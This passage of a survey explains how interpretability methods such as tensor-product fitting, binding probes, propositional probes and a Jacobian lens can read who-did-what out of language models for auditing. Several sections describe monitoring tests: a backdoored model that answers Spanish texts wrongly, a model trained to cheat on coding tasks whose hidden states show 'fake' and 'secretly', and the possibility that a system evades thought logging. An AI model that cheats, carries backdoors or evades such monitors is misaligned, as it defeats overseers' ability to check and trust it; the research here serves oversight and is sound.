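The evidence so far doesn't rule out the simpler scheme, in which "Ana as agent" and "Ana as patient" are unrelated vectors. A formula with enough adjustable numbers can imitate that scheme by fitting each pair separately. McCoy's team showed this by building a small network with an unrelated random vector for every pair. DISCOVER fitted this network almost as well as it fitted one they had built with real tensor products.

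When some pairs were left out of the fitting, DISCOVER handled them well in the network built with tensor products and failed completely in the other built network. If Ana and the role of agent have their own vectors, the fitting can estimate Ana's vector from sentences in which she is the patient and the agent vector from sentences in which other people are the agent. The formula can then calculate a vector for "Ana as agent" without having been fitted to one. If each pair has an unrelated vector, the other pairs provide no basis for calculating it.

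To judge the results on ordinary networks, the team calculated how well DISCOVER could do by guessing. Suppose it has to represent a list of six letters and three of the letter-position pairs are new. The three remaining letters can be matched to the three empty positions in 3! = 6 ways, so a guess is right one time in six. For *n* new pairs, the chance is 1/n!. This baseline is harder to beat than guessing each letter from the whole alphabet.

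DISCOVER beat it by a wide margin for nearly every network when several pairs were new. This included the periods of all seven language models, except at the earliest layer of some, and five of GPT-OSS's six tasks. The exceptions were arithmetic and one of the small transformers. In the team's preliminary arithmetic tests with two new pairs, the best setting got 43% right, compared with 50% for guessing. GPT-OSS may therefore represent numbers and their places in an expression less systematically, even though the formula fitted those vectors well and the edits worked.

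These results depended on adding a penalty to the ordinary fitting procedure. In preliminary tests on the period vectors of three models, accuracy on new pairs was 0% without the penalty and between 86% and 90% with it. The penalty pushes the formula to use fewer dimensions for its filler and role vectors, which makes it harder to memorise each pair separately. It changes only the formula, not the language model, and the team chose its strength using different pairs or different data from the final tests. The penalty seems unlikely to produce correct predictions for pairs that had no systematic relation to the others. But an auditor who applied the method without it would have drawn the opposite conclusion about the same vectors.

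This generalisation differs from the ability that Fodor and Pylyshyn had in mind. The team withheld pairs from the formula, but the language model had met all kinds of words in all kinds of positions during its training. The test therefore doesn't show whether a model can use a word in a role that was missing from its training. In a 2020 test by Najoung Kim and Linzen, networks that had seen "hedgehog" only as a subject often made mistakes when it appeared as an object. McCoy's team suggests that networks may develop systematic vectors only for the combinations they have encountered. If so, a method that reads roles reliably in common sentences may become unreliable in unusual ones, where an auditor would most want to use it.

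### One equation behind four common methods

In DISCOVER, a researcher supplies pairs from the sentence, such as "Ana, agent", and the formula produces the vector that the model should have. If the model's own vector encoded the wrong roles, the formula would still produce the vector for the correct ones. An auditor instead needs to recover the roles from the model's vector. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (Zhang and McCoy, 2026) shows how to do this with the same formula and derives three other methods from it.

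They used 77 occupations and 5 verbs to make 29,645 sentences such as "the actor will see the chef". They fitted the formula to vectors from three embedding models, which turn a text into one vector for purposes such as search, and to three language models' vectors for the period at the end of each sentence. R², the share of the variation in the vectors that the formula reproduces, was between 0.90 and 0.94 for the embedding models and between 0.64 and 0.74 for the language models.

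The lower figures are notable because only three words change from one sentence to the next. The formula adds separate contributions from the subject, the verb and the object. Unless the fitting was poor, the 26% to 36% it misses must come from how the words affect each other, such as a difference between an actor seeing a chef and an actor helping one. Zhang and McCoy suggest the fit is weaker because nobody trained the language models to summarise a sentence in its period.

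**Analogies.** Researchers have known since 2013 that subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the one for "woman" gives something close to "queen". The formula predicts the same for sentences. Subtracting "Carla treated Ben" from "Ana treated Ben" and adding "Carla treated Dan" should give "Ana treated Dan", because the contributions of Carla and Ben cancel. Zhang and McCoy calculated such differences directly from the formula. The resulting analogies were at least as accurate as ordinary ones and needed only one vector from the model instead of three.

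In **activation patching**, a researcher runs a model on two inputs and copies a hidden state from one run into the other to see whether the answer changes. One test began "the actor will see the student. the student will be seen by the", which the model should complete with "actor". Copying the right hidden state from a sentence about a linguist makes the model answer "linguist". According to the formula, the two hidden states differ only in who fills the role of subject, so subtracting the actor-subject pair and adding the linguist-subject pair should have the same effect. Zhang and McCoy tried this at every layer and token of three language models, and the effects correlated with those of ordinary patching at 0.9998 or higher.

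**Sparse autoencoders.** The formula can also supply an autoencoder's features without any training, one for each combination of word and role. Such a feature responds to "actor as subject" but not to "actor as object", so a list of active features would show each word's role as well as the word. Zhang and McCoy tested the features on pairs of sentences, one containing the combination and one not. The feature responded more strongly to the sentence containing its combination about 95% of the time for one language model and more than 99% for the other five. An ordinary autoencoder's features did so 73% to 98% of the time, though it had to find its features without being told which combinations to look for.

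An auditor can use a linear probe to find which word fills a given role in a vector. The probe undoes `W` and `b` to recover an approximate grid, multiplies the grid by the unbinding vector for the role, and finds the known filler closest to the result. All three steps are linear, so they combine into a single probe. For the embedding model EmbeddingGemma, this probe identified the subject correctly in every test sentence, while a probe trained in the usual way scored 99.8%. For ModernBERT, this probe scored 89.6% and the usual one 99.3%. The probes for subject and object use the same vector for "actor", which suggests that the two roles share a representation of the word.

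These derivations explain why four separately developed methods all work on the same models. They are weaker evidence that the models use tensor products, because a model with an unrelated vector for each pair would also produce regular analogies, and patching would work on it too. Zhang and McCoy's formula could have imitated such a model, since it gave each of 82 words a filler vector of at least 128 numbers. They got stronger evidence by withholding pairs, keeping 7 nouns from appearing as subjects and 7 others from appearing as objects. The average R² for the embedding models fell only from 0.97 on familiar pairs to 0.95 on sentences with new ones. They did not run this test on the language models, for which the evidence comes from DISCOVER.

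Undoing `W` is the fragile step. The grid usually has more numbers than the hidden state, so many grids are compatible with the same vector, and the researchers have to choose among them by a numerical approximation. Zhang and McCoy found that this often works but offer no principled explanation of why. It failed in some of their small recurrent networks. In one that reverses lists, the formula's vectors led the network to the correct output 99.96% of the time, so they evidently contained every element. Yet the probe built from the formula identified the first element only 57% of the time, and an ordinary trained probe managed 59%. If a network stored people and roles in this way, a probe might fail to find out who treated whom even though the network itself could tell. (Some networks also store features along curves, which linear methods handle badly.)

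## Can whole propositions be read out of a running model?

An auditor checking why a model is about to bill Ben may find that a hidden state pairs Ana with the role of agent. The auditor also needs to know whether the model takes "Ana treated Ben" to be true or is only considering it, and whether this led to the bill. Chalmers uses the term "propositional interpretability" for attempts to answer such questions from a system's internals. Current methods give partial answers, mostly for short, simple texts.

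### What a thought log would record

A propositional attitude is a stance toward a proposition, such as believing it, wanting it to be true or supposing it for the sake of argument. A model that represents `treated(ana, ben)` might be recording a fact from the clinic's files, trying to get Ben an appointment with Ana, or working out what Ben would owe if Ana treated him. Only a recorded fact would justify billing Ben. Chalmers contrasts a system that believes a war has broken out with one that has a war as its goal.

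Chalmers therefore proposes *thought logging*, in which a second system takes the computational facts about a model and lists the model's attitudes over time. An entry can include a credence, or degree of belief. In the clinic, part of a log might read:

`Judgment (credence 0.9): treated(ana, ben)`
`Goal: billed(ana, ben)`
`Action: send Ben a bill from Ana`

A complete log of a system's attitudes is probably impossible, because a system that believes a proposition p arguably also believes "p or q" for every q. Chalmers suggests logging only the attitudes that are active at a given moment, or the most significant ones. A further step, *reason logging*, would link each attitude to the earlier ones that helped produce it. Chalmers expects the research program to take decades.

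Any such log needs a rule for deciding what a hidden state represents. Philosophers have proposed two main kinds. One is based on information, so a state represents Ana if it occurs when the text is about Ana. The other is based on use, so a state represents Ana if it makes the model act in ways that suit Ana. Probes provide evidence about information, and interventions provide evidence about use. Chalmers doubts that either is enough alone.

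A 2022 experiment on the model GPT-J shows why a model's use of a proposition can be misleading evidence that it believes it. Researchers edited the model so that it completed "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome", and it then advised people to fly to Rome to see the tower. But it still did not complete "Rome has a tower called" with "the Eiffel Tower". The edit had changed only some of the behaviour that goes with the belief.

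### Objections to the project

The most basic objection is that AI systems have no minds and so have no beliefs to log. Chalmers replies that a log can use notions of representation and goal that don't require a mind. A thermostat, for example, represents the temperature as 60 degrees and aims for 70. This is enough for an auditor, who needs to predict what the model will do regardless of whether it is conscious.

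Others might object that talk of beliefs and goals is unnecessary because the weights and activations already determine everything the model does. Chalmers accepts that a computational description may predict behaviour better, but people would struggle to understand it, and it would not explain why the model acted or what different cases have in common. AI psychology may differ from human psychology, but Chalmers expects at least one principle to carry over: a system acts in ways that would achieve its goals if its beliefs were true.

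A more practical problem is that language models are unreliable. If a model's answer changes with the wording of the question, the model may have no stable belief. Chalmers suggests treating such cases as different judgments at different times, so a log entry from one run may not hold for the next.

What a state represents may also depend on the world outside the model. Suppose two clinics each employ a doctor called Ana, and their models are in identical states. The states refer to different people, but nothing inside either model shows which Ana is meant. Chalmers would either give the interpreter facts about the environment or settle for a description such as "the doctor called Ana in this file".

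Chalmers concedes that a sophisticated system could find ways to evade logging. Logs could also expose users' private conversations, and if some future AI system has moral status, they might violate its privacy.

### Probes for a fixed list of facts

In an early experiment, *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (Li, Nye and Andreas, 2021) looked for facts that a text implies but does not state. For example, if a chest contains only a key and "you pick up the key", the chest is now empty. The experiment used two small models, BART and T5, after further training on each of two kinds of text. In Alchemy, people give instructions for pouring and mixing coloured liquids in beakers. TextWorld is a text adventure game with rooms, objects and containers.

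The probe takes a proposition from a fixed list, such as "the second beaker has 3 green", and the model's hidden states for the words that describe the beaker. It then labels the proposition true, false or unknown. The table shows how often the probe got every proposition about an entity right, and how often it got the whole situation right.

| | One entity, BART / T5 | Whole situation, BART / T5 |
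|---|---|---|
| Alchemy | 75.0% / 75.5% | 7.6% / 14.3% |
| Alchemy, assuming nothing changed | 62.7% | 0.0% |
| TextWorld | 95.2% / 96.9% | 48.7% / 53.8% |
| TextWorld, assuming nothing changed | 74.1% | 9.7% |

The hidden states therefore contained information about the consequences of actions, although in Alchemy the probe beat the simplest baseline by only about 13 points per entity. Li and colleagues also edited the hidden states, which predictably changed the text the models generated next.

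A model may not keep all its information about a situation in one place. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) used texts about objects moving between seven boxes. In Llama-3.1-70B, probes found no consistent record of the overall state in the final token's residual stream. A monitor that reads only the latest token's hidden state could therefore miss facts that the model can still retrieve from earlier tokens.

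### Binding identifiers

With a fixed list of propositions, a probe can test for "Ana treated Ben" only if someone thought to include it. A more flexible method would find the people and their properties separately, then work out which properties belong to which people. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, discovered a mechanism that makes this possible. They gave LLaMA-30B short texts saying, for example, that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob lives in the capital of Thailand, and asked which city each person lives in.

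They propose that the model marks each pair with a shared *binding identifier*. This consists of two matching vectors, one added to the hidden state for the entity and one to the hidden state for its attribute. For "Ana is a nurse. Ben is a lawyer", the hidden states would be:

| Token | Hidden state | After exchanging the people's identifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | `ana + person₁` | `ana + person₂` |
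| nurse | `nurse + job₁` | `nurse + job₁` |
| Ben | `ben + person₂` | `ben + person₁` |
| lawyer | `lawyer + job₂` | `lawyer + job₂` |

The model retrieves Ana's job by matching her identifier to the job's. In the last column, the matching job is "lawyer", so swapping the identifiers should make the model answer that Ana is a lawyer.

Feng and Steinhardt could not observe the identifiers directly, so they estimated the difference between two of them. They subtracted the hidden states of people mentioned first from those of people mentioned second and averaged over 500 samples to cancel out the individual names. They then added this difference to the first person's hidden state and subtracted it from the second person's.

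| Intervention | Answers that matched the original text |
|---|---|
| None | 99–100% |
| Exchange the people's identifiers | 0–1% |
| Exchange the attributes' identifiers | 0–3% |
| Exchange both | 97–99% |
| The same edits with random vectors | 97–100% |

The fourth row is the most convincing evidence. Two edits that each reverse the model's answers cancel out when combined, as they should if the model compares identifiers. If the edits had simply damaged the hidden states, combining them would have made the answers worse.

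The identifiers also transferred between tasks. In a test with three pairs, where guessing would score 33%, the model scored 88% with identifiers estimated from the same task, 71% with those from texts about coloured shapes and 47% with those from biographies. However, Feng and Steinhardt also found a question-answering task in which the model uses a different binding mechanism.

Longer texts complicate the account further. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) studied nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters on ten binding tasks. Retrieval by position worked well for entities near the beginning or end of a text but became unreliable in the middle, where the models relied more on two other mechanisms. One uses the word paired with the answer, and the other points directly to the answer. A monitor that reads only one of these mechanisms may do worse on a long clinical record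 than on a two-sentence text.

### Assembling propositions

Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, used binding identifiers to read propositions out of Tulu-2-13B, a model based on Llama 2. Each text described two people and gave each one a country, an occupation and a favourite food, making six propositions. The method has three steps:

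1. Four probes examine every token. One looks for names and the others for countries, occupations and foods, and each reports either a value from its list or nothing.
2. For each country, occupation or food, a formula scores how strongly its hidden state is bound to that of each name.
3. The method pairs it with the highest-scoring name, giving a proposition such as `WorksAs(greg, nurse)`.

The second step relies on a *binding subspace*, 50 of the 5,120 dimensions in the model's hidden states. To find it, Feng and colleagues first erased the binding between two people and two attributes by moving each pair of identifiers to its midpoint, which reduced the model's accuracy to chance. They then calculated which small changes to the hidden states for a name and an attribute, made together, would restore the right answer. With a random subspace instead, the method got almost no texts completely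 right.

They trained the probes only on sentences from simple templates, then tested them on short stories and Spanish translations. They also tried to make the model give wrong answers, first by putting "Always answer the opposite" before the text, and separately by training in a backdoor that made it answer questions about Spanish texts incorrectly. The table gives the share of texts with all six propositions right, followed by the average overlap with the correct set, where 1 is perfect.

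| Text | Asking the model | Propositional probes |
|---|---|---|
| Templates | 100% / 1.00 | 97% / 0.99 |
| Stories | 93% / 0.98 | 55% / 0.90 |
| Spanish | 40% / 0.78 | 26% / 0.78 |
| Templates, "answer the opposite" | 7% / 0.49 | 98% / 0.99 |
| Stories, "answer the opposite" | 4% / 0.48 | 55% / 0.90 |
| Spanish, "answer the opposite" | 6% / 0.51 | 24% / 0.76 |
| Spanish, backdoored model | 0% / 0.00 | 9% / 0.68 |

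The instruction made the model's answers far less accurate but hardly affected the probes. This suggests that the model still represented the facts and went wrong only when answering. The result is weaker evidence about deception, because the model was following an instruction to give the opposite answer. A parser could also have extracted the facts from the text. The probes are most useful for comparing the model's internal representations with its answers. If the model represented Greg as a nurse but its answer contradicts this, misreading is an unlikely explanation.

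The results were more mixed in a test of gender bias, where some texts identified a person with a stereotypically male job, such as a CEO, as female. Both the model's answers and the binding scores were less accurate for these texts than for stereotypical ones, but the binding scores were much less biased. Feng and colleagues conclude that bias affects both how the model binds facts and how it answers questions about them. A probe can avoid only the bias in how the model answers.

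This method could not distinguish "Ana treated Ben" from "Ben treated Ana". It infers the predicate from the kind of attribute, so a country always means `LivesIn`, and it always puts the person first. Neither rule works here because both words are names. The binding score can't determine the order either, because Ana's score with Ben equals Ben's score with Ana. The score was also too noisy to separate the second and third people in a text about three people, although swapping their identifiers still worked.

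### A grid of entities and relations

Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026), in *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, studied texts in which each person has several relations. One of them says that Sean hails from Phoenix and lives in Perm, while Jose was born in Austin and lives in Berlin. They number the people and the relations in the order the text introduces them, which gives every city a cell in a grid:

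| | Relation 1 (comes from) | Relation 2 (lives in) |
|---|---|---|
| Person 1 (Sean) | Phoenix | Perm |
| Person 2 (Jose) | Austin | Berlin |

Dai and colleagues then looked for directions in the hidden states that predict these two numbers. In Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, two to five directions in the middle layers were enough to predict them almost perfectly. When they plotted the hidden states along the two strongest directions, the points formed a rough grid.

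Dai and colleagues tested whether the models use this grid by asking questions such as "given like Sean to Perm, Jose to?" The model has to work out the relation from the example, since the question does not repeat the wording of the text. Moving Berlin's hidden state away from its cell made "Berlin" a less likely answer. Disturbing the hidden states along the grid's directions sharply reduced accuracy, while disturbing them along random directions had little or no effect. When the researchers shifted the number for the person or the relation by one while the model processed the question, the original answer became less likely and the answer from the neighbouring cell became more likely.

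In the gender test that Feng and colleagues had used, this method found the right person 95% of the time for stereotypical texts and 94% for the others. But a grid fitted to texts about one subject often predicted the numbers poorly for another until Dai and colleagues added a correction for each cell. Calculating the corrections requires labelled examples of both kinds of text.

The grid could distinguish "Ana treated Ben" from "Ben treated Ana", because the first would put Ben in the cell for Ana and "treated", and the second would put Ana in the cell for Ben and "treated". But the experiments used cities, jobs and other attributes that never change places with the entities. Dai and colleagues leave open what happens when the same person fills both roles, as Ben does in "Ana treated Ben, and Ben treated Carla". The grid also gives only numbers, so an auditor has to go back to the text to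 learn that relation 2 is "lives in". Relations with similar meanings, such as "works as" and "serves as", lie close together and may be hard to tell apart.

### A workspace made of words

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) use a method that needs no list of names or relations. Their Jacobian lens assigns a direction in the residual stream to every token in the model's vocabulary. To find these directions, they calculate how a small change to a hidden state would affect the model's output at that position and later ones, and average this over 1,000 texts. Moving a hidden state along the "soccer" direction makes the model more likely, on average, to say "soccer" at some point. Applying the lens to a hidden state produces a ranked list of words.

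Usually no more than about 25 of these directions are strongly active at once. Gurnee and colleagues use the term "J-space" for the part of a hidden state that a few of these directions can express, and compare it to a workspace that many parts of the model can read. When they asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport, "Soccer" appeared in the lens before the model named it. Replacing the soccer direction with the rugby direction made the model answer "Rugby".

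They also split the model's vectors for various concepts into the part inside this workspace and the rest. The part inside held only 6% to 7% of the variance, but swapping it brought the new item into the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when swapping the rest.

The lens can reveal things that the output does not. Gurnee and colleagues applied it to a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks. They gave the model an ordinary request for a program that checks credit card numbers and made its reply begin with "I". The lens showed "fake", "secretly" and "fraud" at that word, but showed "code" and "request" for a version of the model without the training that led to cheating.

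Gurnee and colleagues recommend the lens for flagging transcripts but do not consider it sufficient for monitoring. A well-practised bad habit might bypass the workspace, and a plan might involve a concept that has no single-token name. They also acknowledge that a list such as "spider, legs, eight" does not show how the concepts are related.

### Testing the workspace for who does what

Dawlah and colleagues tested whether the workspace contains that missing structure. They used 2,400 sentences in families of four. After each sentence, they asked the model "Who treated someone?" and compared the probabilities of the two possible answers. One family gave these results:

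| Sentence | "doctor" | "lawyer" | Log-odds of "doctor" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The doctor treated the lawyer. | 99.4% | 0.02% | +8.75 |
| The lawyer was treated by the doctor. | 99.5% | 0.02% | +8.37 |
| The doctor was treated by the lawyer. | 26.7% | 72.6% | −1.00 |
| The lawyer treated the doctor. | 8.5% | 90.9% | −2.38 |

The log-odds are positive when the model prefers "doctor", so it answered correctly all four times.

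They then trained probes to read the role from different parts of the hidden state at the end of the sentence. Guessing would score 50%.

| Part of the hidden state | Qwen3.6-27B | Gemma-3-12B | Gemma-3-27B-IT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full residual stream | 98.9% | 97.5% | 97.8% |
| Everything outside the workspace | 98.4% | 94.9% | 97.4% |
| Random subspace of equal size | 64.3% | 58.9% | 59.0% |
| Workspace | 58.7% | 57.3% | 57.4% |

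In both Gemma models, the workspace scores less than two points below the random subspace. It scores much further below the full stream, and more flexible probes did not close that gap.

The high scores come from probes tested on the same pairs of people they were trained on, such as doctor and nurse. When Dawlah and colleagues held out one pair, accuracy on the full stream fell to 28% at the end of the sentence, which is worse than guessing. They attribute this to the design of the probe. Accuracy at the person's own token was 59% to 64%, and in Qwen a random subspace did better than the full stream. A probe trained on doctors and nurses would therefore be unreliable for drivers and passengers.

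Next, they tested steering by pushing hidden states along directions that should make the model represent a person as the agent. In Gemma-3-12B this raised the log-odds of that person's name by 0.94, and the opposite push lowered them by 0.99. But a push can change the answer without changing the binding. Suppose the log-odds of "doctor" are +8 when the doctor is the agent and −2 when the doctor is the patient. A push that adds 1 to both makes "doctor" a more likely answer but leaves the gap at 10. A push that changed the binding should have more effect when the doctor is the patient, since in the other case the doctor is already the agent, so the gap should shrink.

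The gap did not shrink. With the strongest push in Gemma-3-27B-IT, it grew by 0.18, and it grew by 0.22 with a direction for someone who was not in the sentence. However, the edits may have been too weak. When Dawlah and colleagues tried to replace one person with another in the workspace as a check, the probability of the new name changed by less than half a percentage point in every model. They edited one layer and one token, whereas Gurnee and colleagues had made their successful swaps at every token.

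*Ablation.* Finally, Dawlah and colleagues deleted the ten most active workspace directions at the person's token. In Gemma-3-27B-IT, accuracy about roles fell from 99% to 74%, while accuracy about which person matched a professional cue stayed at 92%. Deleting random directions did almost no damage to binding. So the workspace contributes to binding in this model, even though a probe can barely read roles from it. Gemma-3-12B's accuracy about roles also fell, from 88% to 74%, but so did its accuracy about the professional cue, so they do not count this as damage to binding. It is hard to explain why Gemma-3-27B-IT differed, because it was the only instruction-tuned model and also one of the two larger ones.

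These results matter for an alarm that goes off when "user", "plan" and "deceive" appear in the lens, regardless of who is deceiving whom. If a model helps a company catch fraudulent customers, most alarms would have a harmless cause, and a reviewer could easily dismiss the one caused by the model planning to deceive a customer. The alarm is more informative when the task offers no innocent explanation for the concept, as when "fraud" appears during a request for a credit card checker.

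### What is still missing

No method here can log whatever propositions a model represents. The propositional probes combine names and attributes freely, but only from lists that researchers supply. The lens covers the whole vocabulary but does not bind words together. Chalmers suggests using a sparse autoencoder to find concepts and a binding probe to combine them. Other tools describe a hidden state in ordinary sentences, which can express relations. Gurnee and colleagues warn that these descriptions may include things not in the hidden state, so an auditor would need to test them with interventions.

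The propositional probes also don't handle negation or quantifiers. They output a proposition for every attribute they find. Given "Greg is not a nurse", they would presumably still produce `WorksAs(greg, nurse)`, because no step checks for "not". "Every patient is a nurse" contains no name to bind to the attribute. The probes by Li and colleagues can label a single fact false, but the researchers say their tests involved no interesting quantification.

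Attitudes are harder to recover because probes need labelled examples. Researchers can label what a text says about Greg, but they have no independent record of a model's goals. When Claude plays a character, "fictional" often appears near the top of the lens's list of words, which suggests that the model marks what it is about to say as pretence. But nothing in the list links "fictional" to a particular proposition.

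No method records which propositions led to which conclusion. An auditor could use interventions to test one link at a time, but a log of 50 entries has 1,225 possible links from an earlier entry to a later one, and a conclusion may depend on several entries together. With a reliable record of these links, a solver could check whether the premises the model actually used entail its conclusion, as solvers now do for written reasoning.

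## Can checkable structure be built in by design or training?

Researchers use probes and interventions to look for structure in models that nobody designed to have it. Developers can also build structure into the network's architecture, into a grammar that determines how word vectors combine, or into the text the model has to write. These choices make different things checkable, and some reduce performance.

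### A symbol and a role for every word

One early design used the tensor product, which binds a symbol to a role by multiplying their vectors. Palangi, Smolensky and colleagues (2017), in *Question-Answering with Grammatically-Interpretable Representations*, used this design to replace one of the six layers of BiDAF, a strong question-answering network of the time. For each word, the new layer gives a weight to each of 100 symbols and 20 roles, then binds the weighted symbols to the weighted roles. A penalty during training pushes the layer towards selecting one symbol and one role per word. The symbols and roles start with no meaning, and the training data has no grammatical labels.

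After training, Palangi and colleagues looked at which words activated which roles.

| Role | Interpretation | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | determiner | 96% of the words that strongly activated it were determiners, and it covered 70% of uses of "a", "an" and "the" |
| 17 | predicate | 82% of its words were verbs or adjectives, but it covered only 4% of verbs |
| 10 | plural | it separated every "areas" from every "area" |
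| 6 | subject, not object | it was high for 111 of 124 uses of "he" and all 77 of "they", but for only 1 of 27 uses of "him" and none of 34 of "them" |

Role 6 comes closest to distinguishing "Ana treated Ben" from "Ben treated Ana". But the test used pronouns, which, unlike names, change form in English between subject and object, so the network may have learned only to tell "he" from "him". Even a perfect subject role would not identify who did the treating, because "he" is also the subject of "he was treated by Ana".

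The symbols were less tidy. Symbol 27 covered occupations such as "composer" and "chemist", but also "how" and "strict", and some symbols had no clear theme. They could still help trace an error. One question was what type of TV show *Doctor Who* is. The network gave "Who" the symbol it normally used for question words, and answered "Time Lord", which would suit a question beginning with "who".

On SQuAD, a test in which each answer is a stretch of text from a Wikipedia passage, the new network matched the expected answer exactly 66.6% of the time, against 67.1% for BiDAF. Palangi and colleagues conclude that interpretability need not reduce performance, but the network they scored had 600 symbols and 100 roles, while the one they interpreted had 100 symbols and 20 roles. They give no score for the smaller network, so it is unknown how much accuracy, if any, the readable version loses.

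### Codebooks and concept bottlenecks

A codebook is a learned list of vectors. The network replaces each hidden state with the closest entry or a few entries, so an auditor can log a handful of codes instead of thousands of continuous numbers. *Codebook Features* (2023) trained transformers this way, then used the codes to find features and to change the topic of the generated text. It covered only one algorithmic dataset and two language datasets, and topic was the only property of the text it tried to change.

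A small codebook limits what the network can represent, but a large one is hard to read. *Next Concept Prediction in Discrete Latent Space Leads to Stronger Language Models* (2026) averages the hidden states of neighbouring tokens and has the model predict the code for the next group. It splits each vector into segments with separate codebooks, so N entries in each of S codebooks give N^S combinations. For example, 8 codebooks of 64 entries each would store only 512 entries but give about 280 trillion combinations. An auditor could inspect all 512, but an entry's meaning might depend on the others it appears with.

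*Why Struggle with Continuous Latents?* (2026) compresses written reasoning into discrete codes that a decoder can turn back into text. An auditor can check this text, though it may not match how the model uses the codes.

A network with a concept bottleneck first predicts which human-chosen concepts are present, then calculates its answer from them. The survey *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that strict bottlenecks often reduce accuracy, because the chosen concepts may leave out information that the task needs.

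Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, used a looser bottleneck in Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters. It has about 33,000 labelled concepts, ranging from broad topics to matters of style, and about three times as many unlabelled ones that it learns during training. Just before the output, the model splits its hidden state into three parts:

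`hidden state = labelled concepts + unlabelled concepts + remainder`

The last step, which turns the hidden state into a score for each possible token, is linear, so each score is exactly the sum of the three parts' contributions. After "Ana treated", a score of 6.0 for "Ben" might consist of 3.1 from labelled concepts such as medicine, 2.2 from unlabelled ones and 0.7 from the remainder. An auditor can read this breakdown without training a probe.

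The labels mostly record which concepts occur in a stretch of text, so the labelled part is another bag of concepts and would not show who treated whom.

Steerling-8B averaged 51.6% on seven benchmarks. Six older models of similar size averaged 57.8%, ranging from 48.2% for Llama 2 7B to 67.3% for OLMo 2 7B. Their developers used 2 to 16 times as much computation and different data and designs, so this comparison does not show how much the concept module itself lowers performance. Madsen and colleagues also trained smaller models with and without the module, and conclude that the performance loss does not grow with scale. The smallest models are a poor guide to larger ones because the module made up about 89% of the parameters at the 10-million scale but only 4% in Steerling-8B.

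### Tensors shaped by grammar

In 2010, Bob Coecke, Mehrnoosh Sadrzadeh and Stephen Clark proposed a model, now called DisCoCat, that follows Montague's principle that meanings combine as the syntax does, but represents those meanings as arrays of numbers. A word's grammatical type determines the shape of its array. A noun phrase is a vector, and a word that combines with other words is a tensor, a grid with one dimension for each basic type in its own type. The model applies a function to an argument by contraction, which multiplies matching numbers and adds up the results.

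Suppose each person has two numbers, one for medical training and one for need of care, with `ana = (3, 1)` and `ben = (1, 2)`. For simplicity, let a sentence's meaning be a single number. "Treated" is a two-by-two grid with rows (0, 2) and (0, 0). Its rows stand for the subject's two numbers and its columns for the object's.

| Step | Ana treated Ben | Ben treated Ana |
|---|---|---|
| Combine the verb with its object | (0×1 + 2×2, 0×1 + 0×2) = (4, 0) | (0×3 + 2×1, 0×3 + 0×1) = (2, 0) |
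| Combine the result with the subject | 3×4 + 1×0 = 12 | 1×2 + 2×0 = 2 |

The steps are the same as in the CCG derivation, and an auditor can see that each number is twice the subject's training multiplied by the object's need. In this example, the result measures how well the two people suit the verb, not whether the treatment took place, so Ben may have treated Ana despite the low score.

The type fixes the shape of the grid but not the numbers in it. With rows (0, 1) and (1, 0), both sentences would score 7. Equal scores would suit "met", which is mutual, but they would lose who treated whom. Here an auditor could catch the problem by checking whether the grid stays the same when its rows and columns are swapped.

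Larger types quickly become impractical. The table assumes 100 numbers for each basic type, including sentences.

| Word | Type | Numbers needed |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | `NP` | 100 |
| slept | `S\NP` | 10,000 |
| treated | `(S\NP)/NP` | 1 million |
| gave, in "gave Ben the report" | `((S\NP)/NP)/NP` | 100 million |
| with, in "treated Ben with the laser" | `((S\NP)\(S\NP))/NP` | 10 billion |

The preposition alone would need more numbers than Steerling-8B has parameters. Designers can use smaller vectors or approximate the large grids, but either choice limits the meanings the representation can express.

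Tull, Lorenz and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Compositional Interpretability for XAI*, place this approach in a general theory. They describe a model as a diagram of boxes joined by wires, along with a rule that assigns a mathematical object to each part. An interpretation gives some of these parts a human meaning. For example, a wire might stand for brightness, with 0 meaning dark and 1 bright. They call a model *compositionally interpretable* if it has a rich structure of interpreted parts that can be combined in many ways. A transformer can also be drawn as such a diagram, but its internal components usually have no meaning assigned in advance.

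Tull and colleagues give DisCoCirc, a successor to DisCoCat that handles whole texts, as one example. Each person is a wire running through the text, and each verb is a box that updates the wires it joins. In "Ana treated Ben. Carla slept", no box joins Carla's wire to the other two, so Carla's sleeping cannot affect the model's answer about Ben, whatever numbers the boxes contain. Tull and colleagues call this a *no-influence* argument. They also describe *rewrite explanations*, which rely on equations between diagrams. If a model satisfies an equation that relates passives to actives, it must treat "Ben was treated by Ana" and "Ana treated Ben" alike.

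These guarantees are stronger than any a probe can provide, but they apply to the diagram, and a parsing error could produce the wrong diagram. The paper is theoretical and does not measure how much the guarantees reduce performance. It describes learning such structure from data as a difficult problem for future work.

### Allowing only well-formed output

Developers can constrain what a language model writes without changing the network. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. In *constrained decoding*, a program sets the probability to zero for any token that would break a grammar or a typing rule, and scales up the rest. After `treated(ana`, for instance, it would allow a comma but not a closing bracket. The finished formula is always well formed, so the auditor no longer has to check for that.

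Guaranteeing well-formed output adds little for a strong model. GPT-5's translations of SICK sentences were nearly always well formed without the guarantee, but many did not match the reference formulas.

A constraint can also make the model write a false statement in place of a true one. Suppose Ben is a doctor who treated Ana, but the type declarations list only Ana as a doctor. After `treated(`, the model gives `ben` a probability of 0.9 and `ana` 0.1. Without a constraint, it would probably write `treated(ben, ana)`. The type checker would reject this, and someone might then notice the missing declaration. The constraint rules out `ben`, so the probability of `ana` rises to 1 and the model writes something like `treated(ana, ben)`. This formula is false but well typed, so the type checker reports no error and the missing declaration may go unnoticed.

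### Training with a prover

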